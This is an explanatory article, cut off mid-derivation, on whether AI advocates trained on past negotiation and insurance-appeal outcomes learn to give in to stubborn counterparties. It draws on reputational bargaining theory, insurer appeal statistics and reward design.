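# Outcome-Trained AI Advocates and Stubborn Counterparties

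## What is an outcome-trained advocate, and what counts as giving in?

An advocate is a person or an AI system that negotiates, appeals or argues on behalf of a client. Companies now sell AI advocates that write appeals against health insurers, and researchers train language models to haggle over prices and contracts. Many of these systems are outcome-trained, meaning that their developers train them on the results of past cases to do more of what worked. This training may have a side effect when the opponent never gives in.

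One example is an agent that appeals denied insurance claims in the United States. Its developer trained it on thousands of past appeals, in which one insurer almost never reversed a denial. A new client arrives with a good claim against that insurer. The agent could write the same appeal it would write to any other insurer. It could offer to settle for part of the money. Or it could give the claim the lowest priority because of the insurer's record.

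The agent is invented, but real insurers do differ this much. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives figures for prior authorization, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. On the federal marketplace for individual plans, Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed, while Centene reversed 54%. An agent could learn something from such records, but it is hard to know what, because insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they received, for which services, or the reasons for their decisions. The reversal rate can also vary within a company. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older people, where a denial that the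 insurer upholds goes automatically to an outside reviewer.

### One sale, and the terms it needs

The insurer in this case is the counterparty, meaning the party on the other side of the negotiation, claim or dispute.

A buyer will pay at most 100 for a machine, and the seller will accept no less than its cost of 60. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. Neither side knows the other's. The surplus is the total gain from a deal, here 100 − 60 = 40, and the price determines how it is split. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the buyer's share as (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's as (p − s)/(b − s), where b and s are the buyer's and seller's reservation prices and p is the price. At a price of 80, each side gets half the surplus. At 95, the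 buyer gets 5, an eighth of the surplus, and the seller gets 35.

If they fail to agree, each side gets the default outcome, which is what it has when there is no agreement or nobody contests. In the sale, both get zero. After a denied claim, the denial stands and the insurer keeps the money. Nearly all denials end this way. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and customers appealed fewer than 1% of them. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that customers appealed, and only about 4% of those went on to an outside reviewer.

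The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is a poor measure of an advocate on its own. Suppose each buyer values the item at 100. An advocate that closes ten sales out of ten at 95 earns its clients 50 in total, while one that closes six out of ten at 75 earns them 150. Some deals should not happen. If the seller's cost were 110, any price would leave the buyer or the seller worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues made about 35% of their simulated negotiations impossible to settle at a price that suited both sides, to see whether models would walk away.

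### Three ways to train on outcomes

The simplest method is to imitate past successes. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes the usual recipe, which is to let a model attempt a task several times and fine-tune it on the attempts that succeeded. The failed attempts go unused, even though the researchers read 20 of them and could class at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. In insurance, an advocate trained this way would learn nothing from a well-argued appeal that a stubborn insurer rejected, but would learn to copy a sloppy one that an easy insurer granted. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that an attempt may reach its goal through chance in the environment rather than the agent's actions, and that an agent that copies such attempts can end up with very bad habits. For an advocate, drawing an easy opponent is a kind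 of luck too. At least two vendors describe their products in terms that suggest imitation. Claimable's help page *Revealed* says the company trains its AI to recognise patterns in successful appeals, and Odin AI's *Using Data, Not Drama, to Win Medical Appeals* advertises training on more than 100,000 historical approvals. These are marketing descriptions, and "trained on successes" could cover more than one method.

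A developer can instead build a success predictor, a model that estimates from past cases how likely a new case is to succeed, and use it to rank cases. Gartner (2025), in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, built one for appeals decided by an independent third party, using 73,987 case descriptions from New York and California. Given a short account of the denial, the model predicts whether the reviewer will overturn or uphold it, or classifies the account as having too little information to tell. The most accurate version scored 74%. The model can also take the type of insurance and the state as inputs, but it has no separate field for the insurer's name. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, describe a system closer to the agent in the opening case, because it reports the individual insurer's denial rate alongside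 its prediction. However, they tested it on synthetic claims, and it predicts denials, not the results of appeals.

A predictor only scores cases. Giving in happens when a person or a program sorts the cases by score and never reaches the bottom of the list. Gartner warns that a model could wrongly convince patients that they cannot win, but also notes that patients often skip appeals because they mistakenly believe they would lose, a mistake that a good prediction could correct. The training data cover only denials that somebody took to external appeal, so they include no outcomes for the claims that people dropped.

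The third method is reinforcement learning on a reward for the result. The developer writes a formula that scores each finished negotiation, lets the model negotiate many times, and adjusts it towards whatever scored higher. The score for no deal affects how strong an incentive the model has to give in. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reward a buyer with its share of the surplus, give it zero for a deadlock, and give it −1 if it offers more than its budget. In the sale above, a price of 70 would score 0.75, and a price of 100 would score zero, the same as walking away. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, penalise deadlock more heavily. Their seller negotiates contracts with seven to ten terms and scores between 0 for the worst possible contract and 1 for the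 best, but −0.3 for no deal. Against a buyer who will not move, that seller scores better by signing any contract than by walking away. The reward therefore creates an incentive to give in, but only experiments can show whether the model learns to do so.

Developers also combine methods. Bergemann and colleagues first had their models imitate filtered transcripts and then applied reinforcement learning.

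### Concession and avoidance

An advocate can give in by concession, which is accepting worse terms to close a negotiation. The insurance agent does this if it settles a good claim for half its value. An advocate can also give in by avoidance, which is not bringing a case, or dropping it, because of who the counterparty is. An insurance agent that never pursues a good claim for that reason is avoiding.

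Concession is fairly easy to observe because the offers are on record. Bergemann and colleagues measure it as the fraction of the gap between a party's last offer and its limit that the party gives up in each round. A buyer with a limit of 100 who bids 60 and then 80 has conceded half of the remaining 40. Most bargaining involves some concession, and an advocate that never conceded would itself be stubborn. Concession becomes giving in to stubbornness when the advocate accepts worse terms from a party that refuses to move than it would have got from a party with the same reservation price that was willing to bargain.

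Avoidance is harder to see because an appeal that was never written leaves no transcript. Dropping the toughest insurer also raises an advocate's success rate, even as fewer clients get paid. To detect avoidance, researchers have to count the cases or counterparties that the advocate passed over. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) has a metric that could help. It studies a seller that can choose among several buyers, and measures the number of different buyers the seller engages separately from its deal rate and its share of the surplus. This would distinguish a seller that avoided difficult buyers from one that cut its price for them.

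For real insurers, the nearest equivalent is the share of denials that anyone appeals. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that among Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 this share ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to nearly 20% at CVS Health. An insurer's share may be low because patients and doctors avoid appeals they expect to lose, because its denials are better founded, or because its appeals process is more tiresome. The percentages alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

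An advocate can have good reasons to drop a case. It may decline a claim because the claim is weak, or leave a purchase negotiation because the price stays above its client's limit of 100. Dropping a claim can reasonably be treated as avoidance if the advocate would have brought the same claim, on the same policy wording and evidence, against a different insurer.

### Three counterparties that do not move

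A stubborn counterparty holds its position regardless of the merits or what the other side offers. Suppose a seller asks for 95 and is still asking for 95 ten rounds later. This might happen for at least three quite different reasons.

The seller may look stubborn but be telling the truth about its limit. If the machine actually cost 95, the whole surplus is 5 and waiting won't enlarge it, so the buyer can pay or leave. An insurer is in the same position when its policy plainly excludes the treatment.

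Or the seller's cost may be 60 after all, but it has committed itself to 95, perhaps through a fixed-price rule or a reputation for never giving discounts. It would rather lose a sale worth 35 to it than accept 90. An insurer that denies every claim for a certain drug and defends each denial to the last stage of appeal is in the same position. Better arguments in a single case will not change its position, though the policy might become too expensive if enough people fought their denials.

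Bad faith means refusing or delaying what one knows one owes, in the hope that the other side will drop the claim. This cannot happen in an ordinary sale before there is a contract, because the seller does not yet owe the buyer anything. But a seller who has signed at 80 acts in bad faith by refusing to deliver for less than 95, betting that the buyer will not sue. Pressure can work well against this seller, because the refusal only makes sense if nobody challenges it.

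Insurers face accusations of this kind. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an algorithm used in decisions about care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage patients. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the claim denials were reversed on appeal. That rate, if accurate, would be consistent with an insurer counting on people not to appeal, but it would not prove bad faith. KFF points out that high reversal rates can also arise when the original request lacked the required documents. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, Jennifer Oliva worries that insurers could use AI to predict from past claims who will not appeal, though she does not report that they are doing so. Her concern suggests that an insurer acting in bad faith might often give in on appeal while harming people who never appeal.

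The advocate would see the same data from the seller with a true limit and the seller committed to 95. Each asked 95, did not move, and made no deal. The seller acting in bad faith is easier to recognise because the buyer holds a signed contract at 80. Bad faith is harder to recognise in insurance, where every client already has a contract and the dispute is over what it covers, so all three kinds of insurer could send the same denial letter. Yet the best response to a true limit is to accept it or go elsewhere, while the best response to bad faith is usually to press harder. Outside evidence, such as the wording of a policy or the price of similar machines, can sometimes show which kind of counterparty the advocate faces, but an advocate that learns only from labels such as "lost" cannot tell the three apart.

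### Two questions

Testing whether outcome training causes an advocate to give in requires a comparison, ideally of the same advocate before and after training, against counterparties that differ only in how stubborn they are. Seeing a trained advocate give in doesn't show that training caused it, because models can give in without that training. Liu and colleagues found that existing language models, playing the buyer without any of this training, frequently accepted poor offers within the first few turns. Training could worsen that tendency, leave it unchanged or eliminate it.

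A seller who holds out for 95 instead of accepting an even split at 80 gains 15 if the buyer's advocate pays and loses 20 if the advocate walks away. Whether giving in makes stubbornness profitable therefore depends on how often each happens, whether the advocate gives in by conceding or by avoiding, and what would have happened without the advocate. Customers contest fewer than 1% of marketplace denials, so an AI that appealed only half the good claims against a stubborn insurer could still leave that insurer worse off than it is today.

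Giving in can also be the right decision for the client. A buyer who values the machine at 100 and can't get one elsewhere is 5 better off paying 95 than going without, so an advocate that refused on principle would serve that buyer badly. But if the sale convinces the seller that buyers will pay 95, the next ten buyers, who might each have paid 80, lose 150 between them. Deterrence value is the gain in later cases from having fought this one, and it goes mostly to other people. A client who will never meet the seller again has no selfish reason to give up 5 for it.

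An AI advocate might represent thousands of clients against the same counterparty, so in principle it could hold out in one negotiation to get better offers in later ones, but the usual rewards give it no reason to. Liu and colleagues, like Tabacof and Joglekar, score each negotiation separately, against opponents whose underlying models stay fixed throughout training, so holding out in one negotiation never leads to a better offer in the next.

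## When does stubbornness pay in bargaining theory?

Holding out can get a negotiator a better deal within a single negotiation, even if there are no later ones to gain from. Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, when he described bargaining as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions" (quoted in Fanning and Wolitzky's 2020 survey, *Reputational Bargaining*). A seller with a cost of 60 who is free to bargain may well accept 80 for the machine. But if that seller has promised to refund every earlier customer should anyone pay less than 95, a buyer who values the machine at 100 can only pay 95 or leave, and is better off paying. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) gives the example of a union leader who keeps announcing that they will resign unless wages rise by 50%, and who can then hardly accept much less. Having fewer options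 strengthens both the seller and the union leader, as long as the other side knows about the promise and has not made a similar one.

### Bargaining without commitment

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model covers bargaining in which neither party can commit to a position in advance. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1. The other party accepts, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ₁ for party 1 and by δ₂ for party 2, where both numbers are between 0 and 1.

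A proposer has to offer the other side only what it would get by refusing and proposing next. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares that each party keeps when it proposes, and δ₁ and δ₂ the fractions of a deal's value that each party retains after one round of delay. Then 1 − x₁ = δ₂x₂ and 1 − x₂ = δ₁x₁, which gives x₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). When both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 0.53. As the time between offers approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears, and party 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which delay reduces the deal's value to each party. Equally patient parties then get half each. If delay costs a client 3% a month and an insurer 1%, the insurer gets three quarters.

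Only patience gives a party bargaining power here. A party that insisted on 0.6 against an equally patient opponent would not get it, because both know that the insisting party would rather take half now than keep waiting. The parties therefore agree immediately. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2011) point out in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* that this fits badly with strikes and long haggling over prices.

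### When both sides try to commit

According to Pei, Vincent Crawford was the first to turn Schelling's idea into a formal model, in 1982. In the model, each side tries to bind itself to a demand without knowing whether the other side's attempt will succeed. If both succeed and their demands are incompatible, the parties lose a deal they both wanted.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen argued in 2008 that outcomes get worse if binding oneself has a small cost. Pei sets out their reasoning in a version where two parties would split the surplus evenly if both stayed flexible. Neither will pay to commit to half or less, because staying flexible does better. Each knows this about the other, so each knows that any commitment it meets will be for more than half. A commitment to 70% of the surplus would clash with any such commitment, just as a commitment to the whole surplus would, but it would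 win less against a flexible opponent. The only sensible choices are therefore to stay flexible or to demand everything.

In one equilibrium, one party demands everything and the other gives way. Another equilibrium is symmetric and can be very wasteful. If committing costs 5% of the surplus and the parties care only about their expected share, each demands everything with probability 0.9. Both do so 81% of the time, which destroys the surplus, and each party's expected payoff is only 5% of the surplus.

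### Pretending to be committed

In the models above, anyone can commit. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, instead assume that a few parties are commitment types, which always make the same demand and never accept less. Everyone else is flexible but can imitate a commitment type, and the other side cannot tell the difference at first. Most later work on the subject builds on this model.

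Party 1 demands a share a₁ and party 2 demands a₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. Party i is a commitment type with probability zᵢ. A flexible party can concede at any moment by accepting what the other side's demand leaves over. If nobody ever concedes, both get zero.

The parties never try to meet in the middle because a party that changes its demand reveals that it is flexible. Roger Myerson had shown in 1991 that this puts it at a severe disadvantage against an opponent who might not be. Suppose an advocate is known to be flexible and an insurer may be a commitment type. The advocate will wait only if it thinks the insurer is likely to soften soon. Each time the insurer fails to soften, the advocate becomes more confident that it never will, so there must be some last date by which the advocate gives up. An insurer that is only pretending to be a commitment type would not soften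 just before that date, since it would get its full demand by holding on a little longer. The advocate therefore has no reason to wait for that date and should give up earlier, but the same argument applies to the earlier date. If the parties can make offers frequently, the advocate gives up almost immediately, even when the chance that the insurer is a commitment type is small.

Revealing flexibility therefore amounts to conceding. Each flexible party keeps pretending to be stubborn and hopes the other will stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

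How fast the parties concede follows from a comparison that each of them makes at every moment. If party j concedes now, it gets 1 − aᵢ. If it waits for a short time dt, it loses rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)dt through delay. But with probability λᵢdt, party i concedes first, where λᵢ is the rate at which i concedes. Party j then gets aⱼ instead of 1 − aᵢ, a gain of a₁ + a₂ − 1. In equilibrium j has to be indifferent between conceding and waiting. If waiting were better, j would not concede at all for a while, and if conceding were better, j would do it at once. Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives

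λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1).

Party i's concession rate depends on its opponent's impatience, not its own. An impatient opponent will keep waiting only if i is likely to concede soon, so i has to concede faster to keep the opponent indifferent between waiting and conceding.

Only flexible parties concede, so every week that a party holds out is evidence that it is a commitment type. Its reputation is the probability that the other side assigns to its being a commitment type. By Bayes' rule, this equals zᵢ/(1 − Fᵢ(t)), where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that the party concedes by time t. If it does not concede at the start, its reputation grows exponentially at rate λᵢ and reaches 1 at time Tᵢ = −ln zᵢ/λᵢ.

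Both reputations have to reach 1 at the same moment. If the insurer's reached 1 first, a flexible advocate would see that waiting was hopeless and concede immediately. A flexible insurer would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, and then the advocate would no longer be indifferent about waiting. But T₁ and T₂ need not be equal, so the party with the longer time has to concede at the very beginning with some probability. If it doesn't concede, its reputation jumps, and the two reputations then reach 1 together. When j is the weaker party, it concedes immediately with probability 1 − zⱼ/zᵢ^(λⱼ/λᵢ).

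### An insurer and an advocate

Suppose an insurer and an advocate are disputing a claim, and they must agree on how to divide the 1 in legal and review costs that settling would save. Each demands 0.6, and delay costs each of them 1% a week. The insurer is a commitment type with probability 0.10, and the advocate is one with probability 0.01.

Each side's concession rate is r × 0.4/0.2 = 2r, or 2% a week. At that rate the insurer's reputation would take about 115 weeks to reach 1, while the advocate's would take 230. For them to finish together, the advocate's reputation has to start at 0.10 as well. It therefore concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9. (This counts both kinds of advocate. A flexible one concedes at once about 91% of the time.)

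A flexible insurer expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. A flexible advocate expects 0.40, because conceding immediately is one of its best options and yields that amount. Nine times out of ten the insurer is only pretending to be stubborn, but it still expects more than the 0.50 it would get in Rubinstein's model.

The table keeps the insurer's probability of being a commitment type at 0.10 and varies the advocate's.

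| Probability that the advocate is a commitment type | Probability of an immediate concession | Insurer's expected share | Advocate's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50, by the insurer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.50, by the advocate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.90, by the advocate | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.99, by the advocate | 0.598 | 0.40 |
| Near 0 | Near 1, by the advocate | 0.60 | 0.40 |

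An advocate that everyone knows to be flexible concedes almost surely, and the insurer collects its whole demand. The worry with outcome training is that it could make an advocate accept any deal rather than walk away. If insurers found out, the advocate would be in the bottom row.

The advocate's share is the same in the bottom row and the row for 0.10. Making the advocate somewhat tougher takes away the insurer's reward for holding out, but the client gains nothing until the advocate has a better reputation than the insurer. When their reputations are equal, each side gets 0.40, and delay destroys at least a fifth of the surplus. So a developer who looked only at clients' results could see no benefit in making the advocate a little tougher, even though it would make stubbornness less profitable.

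### How much a stubborn party can demand

The example fixes both demands at 0.6, but a flexible insurer would choose which commitment type to imitate, and a greedier demand is not always better. If the insurer asks for 0.9 and the advocate still asks for 0.6, the advocate gets only 0.1 by giving in, so it loses little by waiting. The insurer then needs to concede at a rate of only 0.2r to keep the advocate indifferent, while the advocate must concede at 0.8r to keep the insurer indifferent. Since even a flexible insurer would rarely concede, holding out is weak evidence of its type, and its reputation grows slowly. With the same starting probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, the insurer becomes the weaker party. It concedes at once with probability 0.68 and expects 0.40, compared with 0.58 from the more modest demand.

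This protection disappears if the advocate is almost certainly flexible. When the probability that it is a commitment type falls to one in a million, it has a 0.99 probability of conceding at once to the demand for 0.9. Abreu and Gul prove that as one side's probability of being a commitment type goes to zero and the other's stays fixed, the other side's expected share approaches the largest demand that any of its commitment types makes.

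The outcome is different when commitment is very rare on both sides. Building a reputation then takes so long that the speed of growth matters more than who starts ahead. Suppose that the insurer's probability of being committed is one in a billion and the advocate's is one in ten billion, and that the advocate asks for 0.5 instead of 0.6. The advocate's reputation grows at 5r and the insurer's at 4r. Although the insurer starts with ten times the reputation, it concedes at once with probability 0.9. If the probabilities were 0.10 for the insurer and 0.01 for the advocate, the advocate would still concede at once with probability 0.82, even with the same modest demand.

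Abreu and Gul show that if both probabilities shrink towards zero at the same rate, and there are commitment types for nearly every possible demand, the shares approach r₂/(r₁ + r₂) and r₁/(r₁ + r₂), as in Rubinstein's model. In this limit, any advantage the stubborn party has must come from patience. This may put a patient who needs treatment soon at a disadvantage against an insurer that can wait. Abreu and Gul also find that a party far more patient than its opponent can get close to the greediest demand among its commitment types whenever the opponent is flexible.

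These precise answers depend on where the commitment types' demands come from. Fanning and Wolitzky describe Shinsuke Kambe's 1999 variant, in which each party first chooses a demand and then becomes stuck to it with some probability. In equilibrium, the parties choose demands that add up to 1 and would make them tie in the race. If the insurer becomes stuck with probability 0.10 and the advocate with probability 0.01, and both are equally patient, the insurer asks for two thirds, the advocate asks for one third, and they agree at once. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) lets stubborn types choose their own opening demands and finds that almost none of the predictions hold. When such types are rare, a flexible party could get any feasible share, depending on the equilibrium.

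Another worry is that the parties have to reason a great deal about each other. In 2012, Alexander Wolitzky asked how much a party can guarantee itself against a flexible, rational opponent who may be mistaken about what the party will do. In his model, a party that announces a plan and sticks to it with probability z can guarantee a share of 1/(1 − ln z) by making a demand that rises over time to make up for delay. This share is about 0.30 when z is 0.10 and 0.18 when z is 0.01. The guaranteed advantage from looking stubborn is therefore smaller than in equilibrium, but some remains. It still requires an opponent who draws the right conclusions from a refusal, which a learner that only repeats what worked before may not do.

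### Honest limits and bluffs

A commitment type need not be irrational. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2019 model by Deepal Basak in which some parties have a high reservation price. Those parties behave like Abreu and Gul's commitment types, and parties with lower reservation prices imitate them before eventually conceding. In the sale of the machine, a seller with a cost of 60 can hold out for 95 because some sellers really do have a cost of 95. Without such sellers, a buyer would need some other reason to believe that the seller won't accept less.

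Differences in cost can also bring back long delays. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a buyer who does not know whether the seller's cost is high or low. The buyer can offer a price that either seller could accept, or a lower price, between the two costs, that only the low-cost seller could accept. If the costs are far enough apart and a low cost is likely enough, the buyer makes the lower offer. The high-cost seller then demands the whole surplus because it knows it will never have to accept that offer. Low-cost sellers would like to copy this demand, but they are discouraged because trade at the high price comes only after a long delay. This happens even when commitment types are extremely rare. A buyer's advocate in this position should sometimes let a negotiation drag on or fail, because an advocate that always closed quickly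 would pay every seller the price needed to satisfy a high-cost one.

### Outside options

So far neither party has had an outside option. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that having one can remove the reward for pretending to be stubborn. In Fanning and Wolitzky's account of the result, each party's option has to be worth more than what a stubborn opponent would leave it, but less than its share in Rubinstein's model. In the example, where each side demands 0.6 and so offers 0.4, an option worth 0.45 to each would be enough. A party that became convinced it was facing a commitment type would take its outside option. Flexible parties therefore gain nothing by pretending to be that type, and they settle at 0.5 each. The advocate's share rises from 0.40 to 0.50, even though it never uses the option against a flexible insurer.

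Fanning and Wolitzky point out that this works mainly against aggressive demands. If an insurer could credibly insist on 0.54, the advocate would get 0.46, slightly more than its outside option, and would no longer prefer to leave. An outside option therefore limits what a stubborn party can extract, but that party may still do well by demanding slightly less than the limit.

The value of leaving may also depend on who else is in the market. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci model firms and workers who can leave a negotiation to look for another partner. When finding a new partner takes almost no time, and equal numbers of firms and workers arrive, people no longer concede at once to a stubborn party, but delay reduces the total value the two sides receive. If both sides' commitment types demand 0.6, the two parties' expected shares add up to only 0.8.

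### The threat of a court

Unlike other outside options, a court or an arbitrator can find out who is right. Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, add this to Abreu and Gul's model. In their version, the parties that never concede are those with a justified claim, and a court would rule for them against an unjustified opponent. Unjustified parties can pretend to have a good case and bluff by threatening to sue. The model describes both an insurer that relies on a real policy exclusion and one that only acts as if it had one, but this behavior is not quite stubbornness, which ignores the merits.

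The chance to sue can hurt a claimant with a weak case, because every week without a lawsuit suggests that the case is weak. Suppose that claimants with evidence get the chance to sue at a rate of 4% a week and always take it, and that other claimants never sue. With the earlier numbers, a claimant's reputation of 0.01 grows by 2% a week from holding out but shrinks by almost 4% from not suing, so it falls overall. Bluffing can reverse this effect. If claimants without evidence threaten to sue more often than those with it, not threatening suggests a strong case.

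Ekmekci and Zhang find that the chance to sue can help a bluffing claimant only if the claimant starts with a middling reputation. It never helps when justified claims are very rare on both sides. If opportunities to sue arrive at a higher rate than the claimant's discount rate, their arrival rate replaces the discount rate in the formula for the shares. With discount rates of 1% a week and opportunities arriving at 4% a week, the claimant's share falls from a half to a fifth.

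More access to courts can also prolong disputes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (2021), Ekmekci and Zhang show that if both sides can get to court quickly enough, there may be equilibria in which neither builds a reputation and the negotiation never has to end. The model assumes that the court recognises a justified claim without error.

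An insurance advocate's right of appeal affects bargaining even when the advocate doesn't use it. If an advocate can send denials to an outside reviewer but rarely does, an insurer may reasonably assume that the advocate's cases are weak, even the strong ones.

### One insurer and many clients

Insurers deal with thousands of clients, most of whom rarely appeal. Jihong Lee and Qingmin Liu studied this kind of bargaining in 2013, in which one long-lived party faces a succession of short-lived ones. Their model includes private information and outside options.

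MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) gives a standard result showing the long-lived party's basic advantage. If a sufficiently patient party always takes the same action, the people it meets eventually expect that action and respond accordingly. The party can therefore get about as much as if it could publicly commit to its favourite action.

Suppose clients believe with probability 0.10 that their insurer is a commitment type, which never gives in, and a client will pay to fight a denial only if the chance that the insurer gives in is at least a half. Each time a client fights and loses, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that the insurer is a commitment type, because the insurer held firm when the chance of its doing so was at most a half. Three defeats raise the probability from 0.10 to at least 0.80, and after that nobody fights because the insurer is too unlikely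 to give in. A flexible insurer with thousands of claims ahead of it would defend three denials to achieve this, even at a loss on each.

This only works if later clients hear about the defeats. Most patients have little way of knowing how appeals like theirs have gone, but an AI advocate that pools its clients' results would have that information. Pooling might make an insurer's reputation for refusing more effective, because the advocate would advise the fourth client not to appeal. But the advocate is also long-lived and could build its own reputation.

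Pei's main result suggests that two long-lived parties might moderate their demands. In his model they bargain repeatedly, and whatever they last agreed becomes the default split for the next round. Accepting a bad deal sets a precedent, so both have a reason to resist. If they are patient and committing costs little, there are equilibria in which both insist on half in almost every round. If the default did not respond to their behaviour, they would commit only to demanding everything.

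### One reputation in several negotiations

An advocate that bargains with several insurers at once could use the same tough reputation with all of them. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) finds that, in its model, this never helps the advocate and sometimes hurts it. In the model, a central party negotiates with two others at the same time, and everyone sees every concession. The central party is either a commitment type in both negotiations or flexible in both. If it concedes in one, it has shown that it is flexible, so it immediately concedes in the other too.

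Suppose an advocate negotiates with two insurers over surpluses of equal size. All demands are 0.6, and all parties are equally patient. The tougher insurer is a commitment type with probability 0.10, the advocate with probability 0.02, and the weaker insurer with probability 0.01. If the two negotiations were separate and private, the advocate would expect 0.40 from the tougher insurer and 0.50 from the weaker one, for a total of 0.90. When the negotiations are linked, the advocate expects only 0.80 under Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas. The weaker insurer's share rises from 0.40 to about 0.47, and the tougher insurer's falls from 0.56 to about 0.51.

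The tougher insurer starts with such a strong reputation that it can wait at first without conceding. Meanwhile the advocate bargains with the weaker insurer, but if it concedes there, it loses both disputes. To keep the advocate willing to hold out, the weaker insurer has to concede at twice the usual rate, so its reputation grows twice as fast. The advocate's reputation can't keep up, so the advocate makes up the difference by conceding to both insurers at the start with probability 0.37.

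The linkage makes no difference if the advocate's reputation is at least as strong as both insurers'. If the advocate has the weakest reputation of the three, or ties with the weaker insurer, its total also stays the same, but some of the tougher insurer's gain moves to the weaker one. The advocate loses from the linkage when its reputation falls between the two insurers', and this loss remains even when commitment types are very rare on all sides.

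An outcome-trained advocate might not fit the assumption of a single type. If its training data identify each insurer, it could learn to be soft with one and firm with another. A concession to the first would then reveal much less to the second. That would limit the damage from spillovers, but the stubborn insurer would still keep all the gains it makes in the ordinary two-party model.

### Evidence from people

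Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Two bargainers chose their opening demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, they stayed fixed for a second stage, in which either side could concede at any moment. In some treatments, participants did not know whether their opponent was another participant or a computer that stuck to a fixed demand. In a control treatment, the opponent was always another participant.

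Participants chose the computer's demands more often when they could pass for a computer, as the theory predicts. But Fanning and Wolitzky report that many still asked for an equal split, and that agreements took longer than they should have. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also note that people made more aggressive demands than the model implies. So people seem to understand the value of looking stubborn, but they overuse stubbornness and end up in longer conflicts. The computers were stubborn by design, and the experiment does not measure how common such opponents are elsewhere.

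Embrey and colleagues also found signs of complementary types, parties that open by asking for just what a stubborn opponent would leave them. Dilip Abreu and Rajiv Sethi had predicted these in 2003 with an evolutionary model in which types that earn less than others die out. They found that if a type that always demands 0.6 survives, a type that always demands 0.4 must survive too. An advocate that learned to open with whatever a stubborn insurer usually grants would be acting as a complementary type. It would avoid delay and deadlock but also help keep the insurer's strategy profitable.

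Outside options worked less well with people than in theory. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a later experiment that added them to the same design. Fewer participants copied the computers' aggressive demands, but bargaining was no more efficient because people left too often.

Ideas of fairness may explain some of the stubbornness people bring to bargaining. In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, pairs bargained over each person's chance of winning a prize. When the prizes were equal, they always split the chances equally. When one person's prize was worth three times the other's, agreements clustered around either equal chances or equal expected winnings, which meant a 75% chance for the person with the smaller prize. Many pairs settled only near the deadline, and some never reached a deal.

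Few studies have tested the theory outside the laboratory. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a 2020 study of eBay's Best Offer system, where buyers and sellers haggle over prices. Only about a third of those negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and many failed altogether, some after a long delay. This is consistent with each side taking seriously the possibility that the other is stubborn, but it could also happen if many sellers had high reservation prices.

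## How can training on past results teach an advocate to give in?

An outcome-trained advocate learns to give in if giving in scored better in its training data. It does not need to reason about its opponents, which is how the bargainers in the theory decide when to concede. Whether giving in scored better depends on what the developer counted as success and over how many cases.

In an invented example, an agent appeals denials by two insurers. Each claim is worth $500, and each appeal costs $60, win or lose. Insurer A reverses 60% of the denials the agent appeals, and insurer B reverses 10%. An appeal against A therefore brings in $300 on average and nets $240, while an appeal against B brings in $50 and loses $10. Appeals break even only if the insurer reverses at least 12% of them (60/500), and B falls just short. If the agent's only aim is to make money on each appeal, it will correctly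 stop appealing B's denials.

### Copying the wins

Suppose the developer has records of 1,000 appeals against each of two insurers, A and B. The agent's predecessors won 600 of the appeals against A and 100 of those against B. If the developer trains the agent to imitate only the 700 successful appeals, B accounts for half the appeals on record but a seventh of the training examples.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what an advocate learns from examples like these. In any given situation, exact imitation of successes changes the probability of each action from π₀(a) to

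π₊(a) = π₀(a) × Q(a)/V,

where Q(a) is the success rate of that action and V is the average success rate in that situation. If the advocate knows that it is facing B, B's general toughness lowers Q and V together and cancels out. What matters is whether some actions work better than others against B. If B rejects every kind of appeal at the same rate, the ratio is 1 for all of them and the training changes nothing.

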